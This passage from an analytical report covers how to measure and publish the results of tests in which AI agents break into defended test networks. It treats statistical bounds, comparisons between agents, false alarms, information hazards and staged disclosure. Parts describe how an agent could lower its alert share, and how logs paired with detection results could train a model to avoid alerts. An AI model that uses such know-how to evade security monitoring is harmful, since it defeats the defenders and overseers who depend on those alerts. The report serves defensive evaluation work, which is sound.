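Suppose 36 of the 720 actions in 12 runs, or 5 per cent, had an alert. Treating the actions as independent gives a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. If all 36 alerts came from one run, clustering by run gives a standard error of 5 percentage points, about six times as large. The usual 95 per cent interval would then extend from −5 to 15 per cent. A share cannot be negative, so the interval is a sign that 12 runs are too few for this method. Reporting each run's share would be more useful, because readers could see that one run was unlike the rest.

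Another remedy is to draw whole runs at random, with repeats, and recalculate the result thousands of times. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with groups of related questions, and cites a finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60 per cent too small. But resampling can't add variation that the original runs lack, so if none of the 12 runs had an alert, no resample will have one either.

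### No alert in twelve runs

If an agent completes 12 independent runs and the product never raises an alert, the observed share of runs with an alert, q, is zero, and so is the usual standard error, √(q(1 − q)/N). A standard error of zero would imply that the product can never detect this agent.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against this use of the formula, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT) and therefore on large samples. They simulated test results with a known success rate. Even with 100 observations, the formula's 95 per cent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time. Intervals from resampling were also too narrow.

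A better method is to ask how high the true chance of an alert per run, q, could be before 12 quiet runs became implausible. The chance of 12 quiet runs is (1 − q)^12. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

The product might therefore detect more than one run in five. Counting the actions separately doesn't lower that figure. If all 720 actions were independent, the upper bound would be 0.42 per cent per action, which over 60 actions again gives a 22 per cent chance of an alert in a run.

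| Runs, none with an alert | Upper bound on the chance of an alert per run |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Once there are about 30 runs, 3 divided by the number of runs gives a close, quick estimate. When some runs do have an alert, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, both of which common statistical software can calculate. The exact Clopper-Pearson interval is safe but usually wider than necessary.

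The same reasoning applies to successes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs on Zero Energy, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent. Some laboratories could afford a larger sample, but it would be slow to collect. Thesis9 puts the model's median cost per success at about $168, so 59 runs would cost roughly $10,000. At the median time of 15.4 hours, the runs would take 38 days on a single copy of the range.

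These bounds cover only chance variation. They apply to the same agent, product, settings and network, and are valid only if the researchers fully restored the range between runs. If old alerts remained in the product, the result of run 7 would partly depend on run 6.

### Ten alerts in 200 actions, or four in 20

Suppose Agent A triggers alerts on 10 of its 200 actions and Agent B on 4 of its 20, and both copy the payroll file. Agent A looks four times as stealthy, because only 5 per cent of its actions triggered alerts, compared with 20 per cent of Agent B's. But Agent A also gave the defenders more alerts to act on. If a busy security team had a one-in-ten chance of following up each alert, it would investigate Agent A at least once in 65 per cent of such runs and Agent B in 34 per cent.

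Agent A could lower its share further without hiding anything. If it listed harmless folders in another 200 separate actions, its share would fall to 2.5 per cent, though the defenders would still have the same ten alerts. Researchers can also change the share by dividing the agent's commands into smaller actions. CrowdStrike's claim of 100 per cent detection was based on 20 large steps instead of 174 sub-steps, which raised the share.

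The number of alerts doesn't show when they came. Lead time and the share of runs in which the alert came before the AI reached its goal are together closer to what a defender needs to know.

MITRE largely avoids the denominator problem because every product in a round faces the same scripted sub-steps, except on platforms the product doesn't support. AI agents choose their own steps, so researchers have to make the runs comparable afterwards and give each agent the same instructions about stealth. AISI acknowledged in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* that its earlier ranges did not penalise actions that would trigger alerts. An agent in such a range has no reason to be quiet, so its alerts would be poor evidence of how well it can hide. Instructions may not be enough, though. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues told their attacker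 to work slowly and blend in with normal traffic, but it still scanned and guessed passwords noisily.

### Comparing by technique

Researchers can compare alerts within each ATT&CK technique. Suppose Agents A and B used only two techniques, Network Share Discovery (looking for shared folders) and OS Credential Dumping (extracting passwords from the operating system).

| Technique | Agent A | Agent B |
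|---|---|---|
| Network Share Discovery | 2 of 180 actions (1.1%) | 0 of 10 actions (0%) |
| OS Credential Dumping | 8 of 20 actions (40%) | 4 of 10 actions (40%) |
| All | 10 of 200 actions (5%) | 4 of 20 actions (20%) |

Agent A's apparent stealth has disappeared. The two agents are equally easy to catch when they steal passwords, and Agent A's total is low only because it spent most of its time looking at folders. To get a single number for each agent, researchers can give both the same mix of techniques:

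adjusted share = sum over techniques of (weight × share of that technique's actions alerted on)

With a weight of one half for each technique, Agent A scores 20.6 per cent and Agent B 20 per cent.

This comparison removes the agent's choice of techniques, which may be the main reason it is hard to detect. An intruder might avoid OS Credential Dumping by finding a password in a shared file, but the comparison would give it no credit for that. It also treats every procedure within a technique as equivalent, although products that catch one way of packing up files may miss another. Finally, it leaves samples so small that Agent B's 4 of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 17 to 69 per cent, even if the ten actions were independent.

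### Comparing by milestone

A milestone is a state, such as controlling an administrator's account or being able to read the payroll file, that an agent can reach by different routes. Researchers can compare how many alerts each agent had triggered and how long it had been working when it reached the same milestone. This comparison gives no credit for padding a run with harmless actions. It also suits ranges like Zero Energy, which have no planted route and so no fixed list of steps.

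Which defender does better depends on the milestone. In a test by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues on a network of six computers, the attacker captured its first flag after 29 minutes without a defender, 38 minutes when alias2-mini protected one web server, and 53 minutes when Opus did. Opus was the better defender by that milestone, but the two were equal by the final total, because the attacker ended with four flags against each.

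Some runs never reach the milestone. If researchers compare only the runs that do, they leave out the attacks that the defence stopped, which may have triggered the most alerts. For example, if a product stops nine noisy attacks and misses a quiet one, the comparison would include only the quiet attack. Researchers should therefore report how many runs reached each milestone alongside the alerts from those runs.

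Evaluators also need a rule for runs that break down for technical reasons. On a practice network from the company Hack The Box, eight of ten runs with Claude Opus 4.5 captured at most one of 27 flags because of lost connections and software failures. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues reported the best of the ten runs, which captured eight flags, and disclosed the failures. The best of ten runs isn't comparable with a single run by another model, and an average that included the failed runs would mostly reflect the technical problems.

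### Replaying a recorded run

To compare defences, researchers can record an agent's commands and repeat them on fresh copies of the range, each defended by a different product. All the products then face the same attack, as they do in MITRE's tests.

Replay also allows a paired comparison, which Miller recommends when two models answer the same questions. In Miller's example, pairing reduces the variance of the difference between two models by a third, because part of the variation comes from question difficulty, which affects both. In a replay, some attacks are noisier than others, and pairing removes that variation in the same way.

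Suppose researchers replay 12 recorded runs against two products. Product X raises an alert before the AI reaches its goal in nine runs, and Product Y does so in five of those nine. The products differ in four runs, all in favour of Product X. If the products were equally good, all four differences would favour the same product one time in eight by chance. Nine against five is therefore weak evidence for buying Product X, although it looks like a clear win. Six differences would all favour the same product by chance only about 3 per cent of the time.

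A replay loses the agent's reactions. If the new product blocks the fifth command, a live agent would try something else, while the recording continues with commands that depend on the fifth. Researchers can prevent this by putting the products in alert-only mode, but then they don't learn how well the products block attacks. Even then, somebody has to replace any passwords, process numbers or file names in the recording that no longer exist on the new copy.

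The recording may also favour one product. If the agent found out that Product X was running and avoided actions it expected Product X to notice, Product Y would face an attack designed to evade Product X. Researchers can reduce this bias by recording half of the runs against each product and replaying each half against the other product. The sample size is still the number of recorded runs, because replaying one run against 20 products only shows how they handle that one attack.

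### False alarms and ordinary activity

A product that raises an alert about everything would get a perfect score on all of these measures. To rule this out, researchers need to run harmless activity in the range and count the alerts it causes.

MITRE added both in 2024. Palo Alto Networks reports that vendors faced harmless test activities designed to resemble normal business, 20 in the detection phase and 30 in the protection phase. Forrester describes a protection test that closely mixed harmless and malicious activity, with three techniques as background noise and two as the attack.

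A product with a high detection rate can also have a high false-positive rate. In CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations*, William Booth, who managed the programme, said that some vendors had higher false-positive rates than detection rates. He also described products with 100 per cent detection and a false-positive rate of 90 per cent.

The ratio of the two rates shows how informative an alert is:

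likelihood ratio = detection rate / false-positive rate

For the products Booth described, the ratio is 1.11, so an alert only slightly raises the probability that an attack is happening. If the false-positive rate is higher than the detection rate, the ratio is below 1 and an alert is evidence that the activity is harmless. A product that detects 60 per cent of attack actions with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent has a ratio of 60, so its alerts are much stronger evidence of an attack.

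Testing a product on 20 harmless activities can show that it produces many false positives, but is not enough to confirm that it produces few. A product with no false positives in 20 could still have a true rate of almost 14 per cent, by the same calculation as for runs without an alert. MITRE also made its test activities deliberately difficult, so the rates don't apply directly to office activity as a whole.

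One vendor can distort an average of alert counts. The vendor ThreatDown contrasts its 504 alerts in 2024 with an average of more than 60,520 across all 19 vendors, which implies about 1.15 million alerts in total. Forrester found that one vendor raised over a million alerts, so if the two counts cover the same scenarios, the other 18 averaged at most about 8,300. ThreatDown's number is still low, but the comparison with the average makes it look far more unusual than it was.

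False alarms can also inflate the share of runs with an alert, especially when runs are long. If a product raises false alarms at random, once every ten hours on average, a 15.4-hour run has about a 79 per cent chance of containing at least one, even if the agent does nothing. Researchers should therefore match each alert to an action and also measure how often alerts occur in equally long periods without an agent.

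In CISA's two attacks, the security team that never noticed the intruders had been overwhelmed by thousands of routine alerts, according to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope*. A study without background activity would miss this kind of failure, because any alert would stand out.

The background activity in a test range should now include ordinary AI agents. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related alerts rose by 685 per cent between February and June 2026, and that 94.1 per cent of them were noise. An employee's coding assistant may search folders, run scripts and connect to servers, much as an attacking agent does. If the attacker is the only agent in the range, a product can score perfectly by raising an alert about every AI agent, but in a real company it would also raise alerts about the agents that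 staff use.

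## Which published details could help attackers

The record of action 27 in the payroll run shows that the EDR product had no trace of the packed-up file. That information is useful to an intruder as well as to the vendor. Most fields in a detection record are much less useful to an intruder, so researchers should judge each field separately.

### Information hazards in a detection record

The term "information hazard" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines it as a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the chance that someone will spread it, when the information could do harm or help somebody do harm. The definition excludes false information, though that can be harmful too. A detection record that wrongly credits a product with an alert is therefore an error, not an information hazard, even if a company buys the product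 because of it.

Several of Bostrom's types of information hazard apply to detection records. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a weapon, and working attack code is the closest equivalent here. An idea hazard comes from a general idea alone, because a capable person who knows something is possible can often work out the details.

An attention hazard is the risk created by pointing people to facts that are already public. Attackers have many methods to choose from, so a list of those that went unnoticed saves them a long search. Security Risk Advisors' ready-made query for the techniques that most products missed is a mild example, because MITRE had already published all the data.

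Bostrom lists possible harms but deliberately does not weigh them against the benefits of publishing, so calling a field an information hazard doesn't determine whether it should be published.

### Eight fields

| Field | Who gains | How much is already public | What defenders can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique label | Mostly defenders | Almost everything, in ATT&CK | Check whether they have a detection for the technique |
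| Exact command | Both sides | Much of it for known methods, nothing for new ones | Search their own logs and write a detection |
| Exploit code (a program that uses a software flaw to break in) | Mostly attackers, until customers install a fix | Some of it for old flaws, nothing for new ones | Little, unless they make the software |
| Agent's prompt and tools | Unskilled attackers, and researchers repeating the test | Several complete attack tools | Study how the tool behaves |
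| Product name | Buyers, the vendor, and attackers who face that product | MITRE names every product it tests | Ask the vendor for a repair, or choose another product |
| Missed action | The vendor, its customers and attackers | Many misses of known methods | Add a detection or a second source of data |
| Screenshot | Readers who want to check a result | MITRE's large collection | Learn what the alert looks like |
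| Configuration | Customers, and attackers who learn which protections were off | MITRE's page for each vendor | Change their own settings |

Technique labels are the easiest details to release. Prophet Security's *What OpenAI Astra Means for Security Operations*, written before the Zero Energy results, notes that every technique GPT-6 Astra had demonstrated already had an ATT&CK entry, so security teams could check their detections against the list. The FBI published more than labels in its alert about Artex, an openly released program that turns a language model into an intruder. The alert, reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), describes Artex's techniques and gives indicators of compromise, which are traces that show an intruder has been in a network.

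The detection record for the payroll run gives line numbers instead of commands. The commands and any exploit code would become public only if the researchers also released the agent's log. Commands are useful to defenders because company logs often store them and analysts can search for them. But if an agent finds a new flaw in a database program, only the program's maker can repair it, and most customers can do little with the exploit code in the meantime. Irregular faced this problem when GPT-6 Astra found such a flaw in a widely used database system. The company withheld the details and is reporting the flaws to those responsible for the software.

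Artex also shows what can happen when a developer publishes an agent's tools. The developer released it on the code-sharing site GitHub in July or August 2026 (accounts differ), and attackers were using it by August. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that the FBI found Artex lets people with minimal technical expertise attack several targets at once. The developer removed it in October, but copies kept spreading. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 Artex control pages visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some of these pages belonged to researchers and legitimate testers rather than attackers, but the count does show that withdrawing a tool after publication may achieve very little.

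A prompt on its own is much less dangerous than a complete tool. Zorz reports that the agents in the Zero Energy test received only an objective. An attacker would learn almost nothing from it, because the ability to reach it came from the model. A long prompt that explains how to get past particular defences would be more useful to an attacker. Researchers should check what a prompt contains before deciding whether to publish it, and assess the software around the model separately.

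Naming a product can embarrass its vendor, which Bostrom also counts as an information hazard. Vendors have an interest in presenting embarrassment as a security risk. But if the record doesn't name the product that missed an action, neither buyers nor that product's existing customers can use the result.

Screenshots of alerts need care because they often show the command that caused the alert, along with file names, accounts and addresses. If researchers withhold a command from the text, readers can still get it from a screenshot that leaves it legible.

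Configurations are often worth publishing even though they show which protections were off. A customer with the same settings can change them the same day, without waiting for the vendor.

### The argument for withholding missed actions

Missed actions are the hardest field to judge. The argument for withholding them has three premises:

1. A list of missed actions is a list of a product's blind spots.
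2. Attackers can use the blind spots sooner than defenders can repair them.
3. AI agents' runs contain methods that nobody has published, so the list would tell attackers something new.

The conclusion that researchers should keep missed actions out of the public record also depends on an unstated premise that publishing them would do more harm than good.

**Blind spots.** A miss in a test may come from the test's settings or criteria rather than from a blind spot in the product that companies use. For example, MITRE entered "None" for Endgame because someone had to retrieve the events by hand. Products also change quickly, as Prinos and Brush found with Microsoft Defender, so an attacker who relied on an old miss could be caught.

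A published miss is more likely to help attackers when a product misses the same action in every run, or when many products miss it. Those are also the results that defenders most need to know about. An intruder who wanted to finish before anyone noticed could also use a list of actions that a product recorded without raising an alert.

Attackers can also look for blind spots themselves by installing a product on their own computers and attacking it. Palk (2026) points out in *Improving Your Simple Windows Domain for Offensive Testing* that good EDR software usually costs money and that some vendors may not want customers to practise evading it, although at least one capable product is free. Attackers therefore learn more from a published miss when the product is expensive and its vendor is selective about customers than when the product is free. A state's hackers can probably obtain both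 kinds of product, so publishing misses would mainly help criminals with less money.

How long a repair takes depends on what was missing. ESET, one of the vendors in the MITRE tests, says that when its product had recorded a sub-step without flagging it, its staff wrote a new detection during the test. The product then flagged the sub-step when MITRE repeated it. But ESET wanted to see how the new detections performed on real-world data before adding them to a future version, so a vendor can write a repair within days and still take much longer to deliver it. ESET also lets customers write their own detections, so a customer who reads about a miss doesn't have to wait for the new version.

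These repairs worked because the product already had the data. When the product recorded nothing, as in action 27, the vendor would have to change what the software collects, which is likely to take longer.

There is some evidence that attackers would be faster. Malicious use of Artex began within weeks of its release, and some Artex intrusions went from choosing a target to obtaining privileged access in under three hours. An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). However, the NCSC's chief executive said in November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). That figure is about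 software flaws, so it is only weak evidence of how fast vendors improve their detections.

Publishing a miss probably helps attackers if the vendor first learns of it on the day of publication. Testers can avoid this by telling the vendor earlier. MITRE Engenuity lists a feedback stage between processing the results and publishing them, and SE Labs says its disclosure before publication will help vendors find gaps in their products, as Poireault reports.

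**New methods.** Most of the methods AI agents use are already known. The NCSC describes real intrusions with Artex and similar tools and says none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

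But some runs contain new methods. Irregular's tests uncovered previously unknown flaws, and in Zero Energy the two successful models devised new techniques, drawing on cryptography and the inner workings of operating systems. Prophet Security's point about ATT&CK is consistent with this, because a new procedure can fit under an old technique. "Credential Access" describes a stolen password whether the agent guessed it or used a method no human had thought of. Researchers therefore can't assume a method is already public because it has a label.

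The third premise is true of some actions and false of most, so it cannot justify withholding every miss.

### What MITRE's experience can settle

Since 2018, MITRE has published which attack steps named products missed. It also publishes its emulation plans, the instructions for imitating each attacker. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense maintains a library of such plans, which give the attackers' actions step by step, with commands and source code. According to MITRE, the center's director said when the library opened that it would make it much easier for defenders to test and improve their defences. The first plan imitated FIN6, a criminal group that had stolen an estimated $400 million through credit card data.

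MITRE Engenuity's *Adversary Emulation Library* (2020) allows people to use the material only with explicit authorisation. Criminals can ignore that condition, so it offers little protection.

It is hard to tell whether publishing these results has caused harm, because an intruder who chose a method after reading them would leave the same traces as one who thought of it independently. Nobody appears to have measured how often intruders use the results this way. MITRE's eight years of publishing show that a large organisation, dozens of vendors and their customers have found the practice tolerable, but they don't prove that releasing missed detections is safe.

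MITRE's plans also add little to what attackers know, because the ATT&CK Evaluations library copies the methods of specific, named attackers from public reports. The results add which products miss those methods, which the reports did not show. An AI intrusion study can produce entries that repeat public methods, entries that show which methods products miss, and entries of a kind MITRE does not publish.

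| | The defences registered it | The defences missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Known method | Attackers learn that it is risky | Attackers learn where it still works |
| New method | Attackers learn the method, and that one product notices it | Attackers learn the method, and that it goes unnoticed |

MITRE's experience is reasonable evidence for publishing the details in the top row, such as an agent's failed password guesses or even an undetected search for shared folders, but it is not evidence about the bottom row, where publishing the details would give attackers a new method. A new method belongs in that row even if the defences detected it, because another company may use a product that would miss it.

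### Full logs as training material

An agent's complete log contains more than a detection record because it has each command, the computer's reply and the agent's next attempt, including the attempts that worked. Other developers could train a model on these examples. If they also had the detection result for each action, they could train the model to raise fewer alerts by favouring successful actions that raised none.

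Martin reports that the NCSC considers current AI attack tools noisy and easy to detect, but warns that this may change if future tools prioritise stealth. Defenders would then lose one of their present advantages. A log with detection results would be more useful to someone building a stealthy tool than a log without them.

It is unclear how much a published log would help attackers. Twelve runs on one network are a narrow set of examples, and a developer with a working range can generate new ones. Hack The Box advertises a range for AI agents on its *Cyber Mastery* page as a platform for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. A model would probably learn more from such a range than from a fixed log. The risk would grow if many laboratories published their logs in the same format.

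The logs would help an attacker's model to hide, but defenders could also train their own model on them to find it. Defenders cannot do this with MITRE's tests because MITRE keeps its system logs private.

The length of full logs is another problem. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes), so twelve runs of that length would total almost 900 million. Some of that is probably text that the model read repeatedly, but the rest could still be too much for people to check for new exploits before release. Researchers should not publish a full log that they cannot check. Readers would also gain little from a log that long, because the few important events would be hard to find.

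### Spoiled ranges and the leaked-tool allegation

Publishing a route through a range can ruin the range for later tests that depend on the agent not knowing the route. Bostrom uses "spoiler hazard" for the similar risk that information will ruin fun that depends on suspense, such as watching a recorded football match without knowing the score.

Publishing how a model broke into a test range can make the range less useful for later tests. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy and, as Constantin reports, expected it to stay unsolved for much longer. It intends to test other companies' models there. If a model had already read how GPT-6.2 Astra got in, it could succeed from memory, and comparing the two would be worthless. AISI cut the range off from the internet, which stops a model from looking up the answer during a run, but the model could still have learned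 it in training.

More than one organisation may use the same test network. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* offers dozens of ready-made scenarios, so a customer who published the solution to one could spoil it for other customers.

Leaving out the commands doesn't fully prevent this, because an ordered list of techniques, targets and outcomes is still a usable set of directions. According to the entry for action 13 in the payroll run, the agent found a password in a shared file on the file server. The next agent could go straight to that file. The detection results are safer to publish, because knowing that an alert appeared at 10:19 does not help a model find the payroll file.

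Vendors can also benefit from advance knowledge of a test. Chelmo claims that vendors built MITRE's leaked tool into their products in the round that imitated the hacking group Turla. Chelmo names no vendors, and no independent confirmation appears to be public.

The mechanism is still plausible. Threat intelligence includes lists of known malicious files, so a product with MITRE's tool on its list could raise an alert as soon as the tool appeared, without detecting anything the tool did. Researchers could check for this by repeating part of the attack with a newly written tool. If the detections disappeared, the product had probably been identifying the original tool rather than its behaviour.

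An AI agent that writes its own tools during a run makes this kind of preparation harder because there is no fixed tool to leak. Publishing those tools would bring the problem back if the researchers later replayed the same run against other products.

### The case against secrecy

Withholding results also has drawbacks. *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), predicts that attacks by AI agents will be far harder to detect and proposes several new layers of defence. The NCSC finds today's AI attacks easy to detect. Both could be right, since one is a forecast and the other describes current tools. But a government deciding how much to spend on new defences needs to know how quickly AI attacks are becoming harder to detect, and it can't learn that from success rates.

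Outsiders also need a way to check claims about danger made by people who stand to gain from them. A security vendor can sell more by describing AI intruders as impossible to detect. An AI company might want its model to look powerful or easy to control. AISI has no product to sell, but readers cannot use its success rates to check such claims. People could challenge CrowdStrike's claim of 100 per cent detection only because MITRE had published the misses.

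Failures are often the most instructive part of a test. Geller (2026) reports in *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* that CISA said its two simulated attacks held lessons for many organisations. A report covering only the water utility's quick response would have omitted the organisation where nobody reacted.

Secrecy can also draw attention to what it is meant to hide. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it. Similarly, an attacker who sees that researchers removed one action from a record knows which part of the run to investigate.

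These are good reasons to publish what the defences registered, but much weaker reasons to publish how the attack worked, because readers don't need exploit code to check whether an alert appeared. Supporting the detection record conflicts with withholding the attack method mainly when a reader doubts a "None" for a new method, because evidence that the action took place may reveal the method.

### A test for each field

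A publisher can ask five questions about every field of an action:

1. Could an attacker already find this information elsewhere, in the same detail? A matching ATT&CK technique is not enough.
2. Would it give an attacker a new ability or save a lot of work, either alone or together with the other published fields?
3. Can vendors or customers use it to close the gap, and have they had time to do so?
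4. Which of the study's claims would readers be unable to check without it?
5. Would it give away part of the solution to a range that somebody still uses?

The publisher should release a field if it gives attackers nothing useful and would not spoil a test range. If the field gives them a new and useful method that defenders have not yet had time to counter, the publisher should withhold it from the public record, however much it would help readers. For anything in between, the decision rests on the fourth question, whether any claim depends on the field. The publisher can freely leave out a field that no claim depends on, but needs a strong reason to leave out one that supports the main result.

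Action 4 in the payroll run was password guessing, an old method that the product caught, so the publisher can release the whole entry, including the alert and the product's name.

Action 27 is a harder case. The agent packed up the file with an ordinary utility, and MITRE's 2022 results already showed that nearly all products had missed a version of the same technique. The entry would still reveal that this particular product missed it, and customers could respond by collecting the data from another source. The publisher should tell the vendor first and then release the entry. If the agent had instead invented its own way of packing up the file, the publisher could still include the technique and the "None" but should leave out the commands and any code.

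Action 13 fails only the fifth question. Searching shared files for passwords is a familiar method, and a company that reads the entry can search its own files the same day. The publisher can release the entry after moving the password elsewhere in the range.

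## Publishing part of the record, later or to fewer people

Researchers can release a field later or share it with fewer people if it is too dangerous to publish now. They can describe an exploit once customers have installed a fix, or give a vendor a log that it can use but that would be dangerous to make public. The table compares five options between full release and publishing only a success rate.

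| Option | What readers can still check | What readers lose | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay until a fix exists | Everything, eventually | Current information | The fix never comes, or the researchers never publish the rest |
| Removing commands and exploit code | Detection results, timing and totals | Proof that the action happened as described | A screenshot gives the method away |
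| Grouping by tactic | Broad strengths and weaknesses | The order of events and differences between methods | A group with one action reveals that action |
| Coded product names | How much the products differ | Whether their own product failed | Prices or screenshots identify the product |
| Graded access | The reviewers' conclusions | The chance to check for themselves | A reviewer leaks the record or is not independent |

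### Delay and coordinated disclosure

Security researchers already have a routine for software flaws, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maker and publishes the details when a fix is available or a deadline has passed. Without a deadline, the maker could postpone publication indefinitely and would have less reason to fix the flaw quickly.

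CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, normally gives a software maker 45 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90. If the maker delivers a fix within that time, Project Zero waits another 30 days so that customers can install it. If attackers are already using the flaw, Project Zero shortens the 90 days to seven.

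In July 2025 Project Zero also began announcing, about a week after each report, which company received it, which product it concerned and when the deadline would expire. The technical details stay private until later. An AI intrusion study could treat a withheld action the same way, so readers would know from the start that something was missing and when to expect it.

Missed detections are harder to fit into this routine. A vendor may write a detection that catches the agent's exact commands but misses a slight variation, and then report the gap as closed. Researchers could give the vendor 90 days, repeat the action with small changes, and publish both results.

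The right delay also depends on how easily someone else could find the same method. If 10 of 12 independent runs found it, other people with access to the model will probably find it too, and a long delay mostly keeps defenders uninformed. If only one run found it, after many hours of work, a delay protects customers better.

Readers may suspect that the researchers changed the record during the delay. To rule this out, the researchers can publish the record's hash on the first day. A hash is a short string that a standard program calculates from a file, and changing a single character in the file produces a different string. When the record appears, anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the results. The researchers should add random text to the file before hashing it, because an attacker could otherwise guess a short entry by hashing likely versions until one matched. A matching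 hash shows that nobody altered the record after the first day, but not that the record was accurate.

### Removing commands and grouping actions

Readers who mainly want to know what the defences noticed lose little when researchers remove the commands. Researchers should blank the command fields but keep the entries, because deleting entries can distort the detection rate. Suppose five of the 25 actions in a run raised alerts, a rate of 20 per cent. If the researchers delete five dangerous actions that raised no alert, the published rate rises to 25 per cent, which makes the defences look better than they were.

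Grouping results by tactic removes more detail. If a study reported only that a product raised alerts on two of nine Credential Access actions, readers could not tell whether the product had caught password guessing or the theft of passwords from memory, or whether the alerts came early enough to be useful.

A total can hide differences between products. For its *Endpoint Prevention and Response (EPR) Test 2025* (2025), the testing company AV-Comparatives ran 50 attack scenarios against each of 12 products. Each scenario had up to three phases: gaining a foothold, spreading through the network and reaching the valuable data. Over all three phases, every product, including two that failed certification, stopped all 50 attacks.

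Bitdefender's product stopped all 50 attacks in the first phase, while one of the failed products stopped 37. The other 13 attacks got further into the network, and three of them reached the final phase. Grouping the results by phase showed this difference, which a single total would have hidden.

Small groups create the opposite problem because their totals can reveal individual results. If a run has only one Exfiltration action, "0 of 1" is the result for that action. Researchers could merge any group with fewer than five actions into a neighbouring one, although readers would then learn even less about each tactic.

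### Coded product names

Vendors that fail certification in this test may stay anonymous. Ten of the 12 products appear under their own names, and the other two appear as "Vendor A" and "Vendor B". AV-Comparatives still publishes their combined scores of 89.7 and 91.7 per cent, which are below the required 92. The named products scored between 95.3 and 99.7 per cent, so without the anonymous entries the lowest score in the test would seem to be 95.3.

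The codes may not hide the vendors' identities well, because the report also gives list prices over five years: $300 per computer for Vendor A and $195 for Vendor B. Anyone who collected price quotations could narrow down the candidates.

Screenshots are harder to disguise, because a security analyst who uses a product every day would recognise its layout with the logo covered, and probably the wording of its alerts. Researchers could retype each alert in a common format with the time, computer, process and severity, but readers would then have to trust that they had copied it accurately. Replacing product names with codes also doesn't hide two vendors' results from each other if theirs are the only products in the study, because each can recognise its own results and know the rest are the other's.

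Leaving failed products out altogether is worse for readers. AV-Comparatives' *EDR-Detection-Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026) describes a test similar to MITRE's. It has 14 stages, runs products in detection-only mode and distinguishes alerts from telemetry. AV-Comparatives lists the nine products that passed and gives the other vendors private feedback. It does not say how many took part, so readers can't work out the pass rate. Customers whose product isn't listed can't tell whether it failed or never entered.

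### SE Labs' PIVOT and other forms of graded access

PIVOT (*Precise Insight and Visibility Of Tactics*), SE Labs' rival to MITRE's tests, gives different readers different amounts of evidence. Buyers get a comparison of the products, vendors get detailed evidence about their own product, and industry analysts get comparative test data. Simon Edwards, SE Labs' chief executive, told Poireault that analysts at Gartner and Forrester can add their own interpretation of the evidence, so buyers do not have to take SE Labs' conclusions on trust.

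These analysts can check whether a screenshot supports a result, but they are less likely to notice a mistake in how SE Labs carried out an attack. Forrester's *How I Apply Third-Party Lab Results In My Security Operations Research* explains that the firm does no lab testing for its own product comparisons. Both firms also have security vendors among their clients, so buyers may want a reviewer from outside the industry too.

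PIVOT keeps some information secret, but only while the test requires it. SE Labs publishes its methodology beforehand but does not reveal which hacking groups it is imitating until testing is complete. According to SE Labs, vendors know when the test starts and ends but not when the attacks will come. This secrecy makes the results more trustworthy, and readers lose no information because it ends before publication.

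Vendors joined the pilot on the understanding that its results would stay private. SE Labs' *Inside the PIVOT Pilot* calls this the one key difference from the main test, whose results the company promises to publish even if they are uncomfortable for individual vendors. A private pilot lets a vendor learn roughly how it would score before it decides whether to enter the public test. SE Labs names Cisco and Trend Micro among the pilot's participants, but not among the five vendors it currently names for the public test. That list may be incomplete, and vendors can skip a test for reasons other than their expected score.

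SE Labs' *Public and private testing* says that vendors in a comparative test must decide before the test starts whether to publish. For a report on a single product, however, the vendor can decide after seeing the result, so the published single-product reports are probably skewed towards good results. An AI developer with a veto over a finished study could produce the same bias, so researchers should settle the release plan before the first run.

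Governments and companies often use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for how widely a document may be shared. TLP:RED restricts it to the individual recipients, TLP:AMBER+STRICT restricts it to their own organisation, and TLP:CLEAR allows anyone to see it. One copy of CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024), a report on a simulated attack, is marked TLP:AMBER+STRICT with a note that it will be published as TLP:CLEAR. A research group could use the same labels when sharing a record with vendors and government bodies first, but it would have to trust them, because the labels can't prevent a recipient from forwarding the file.

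Vetted researchers could instead read the logs on a computer that prevents copying. This makes leaks less likely, but the publisher may choose researchers likely to agree with it. One remedy is to give the researchers the right to publish their disagreement without the publisher's permission, as long as they leave out the dangerous details.

### CISA's report on two organisations

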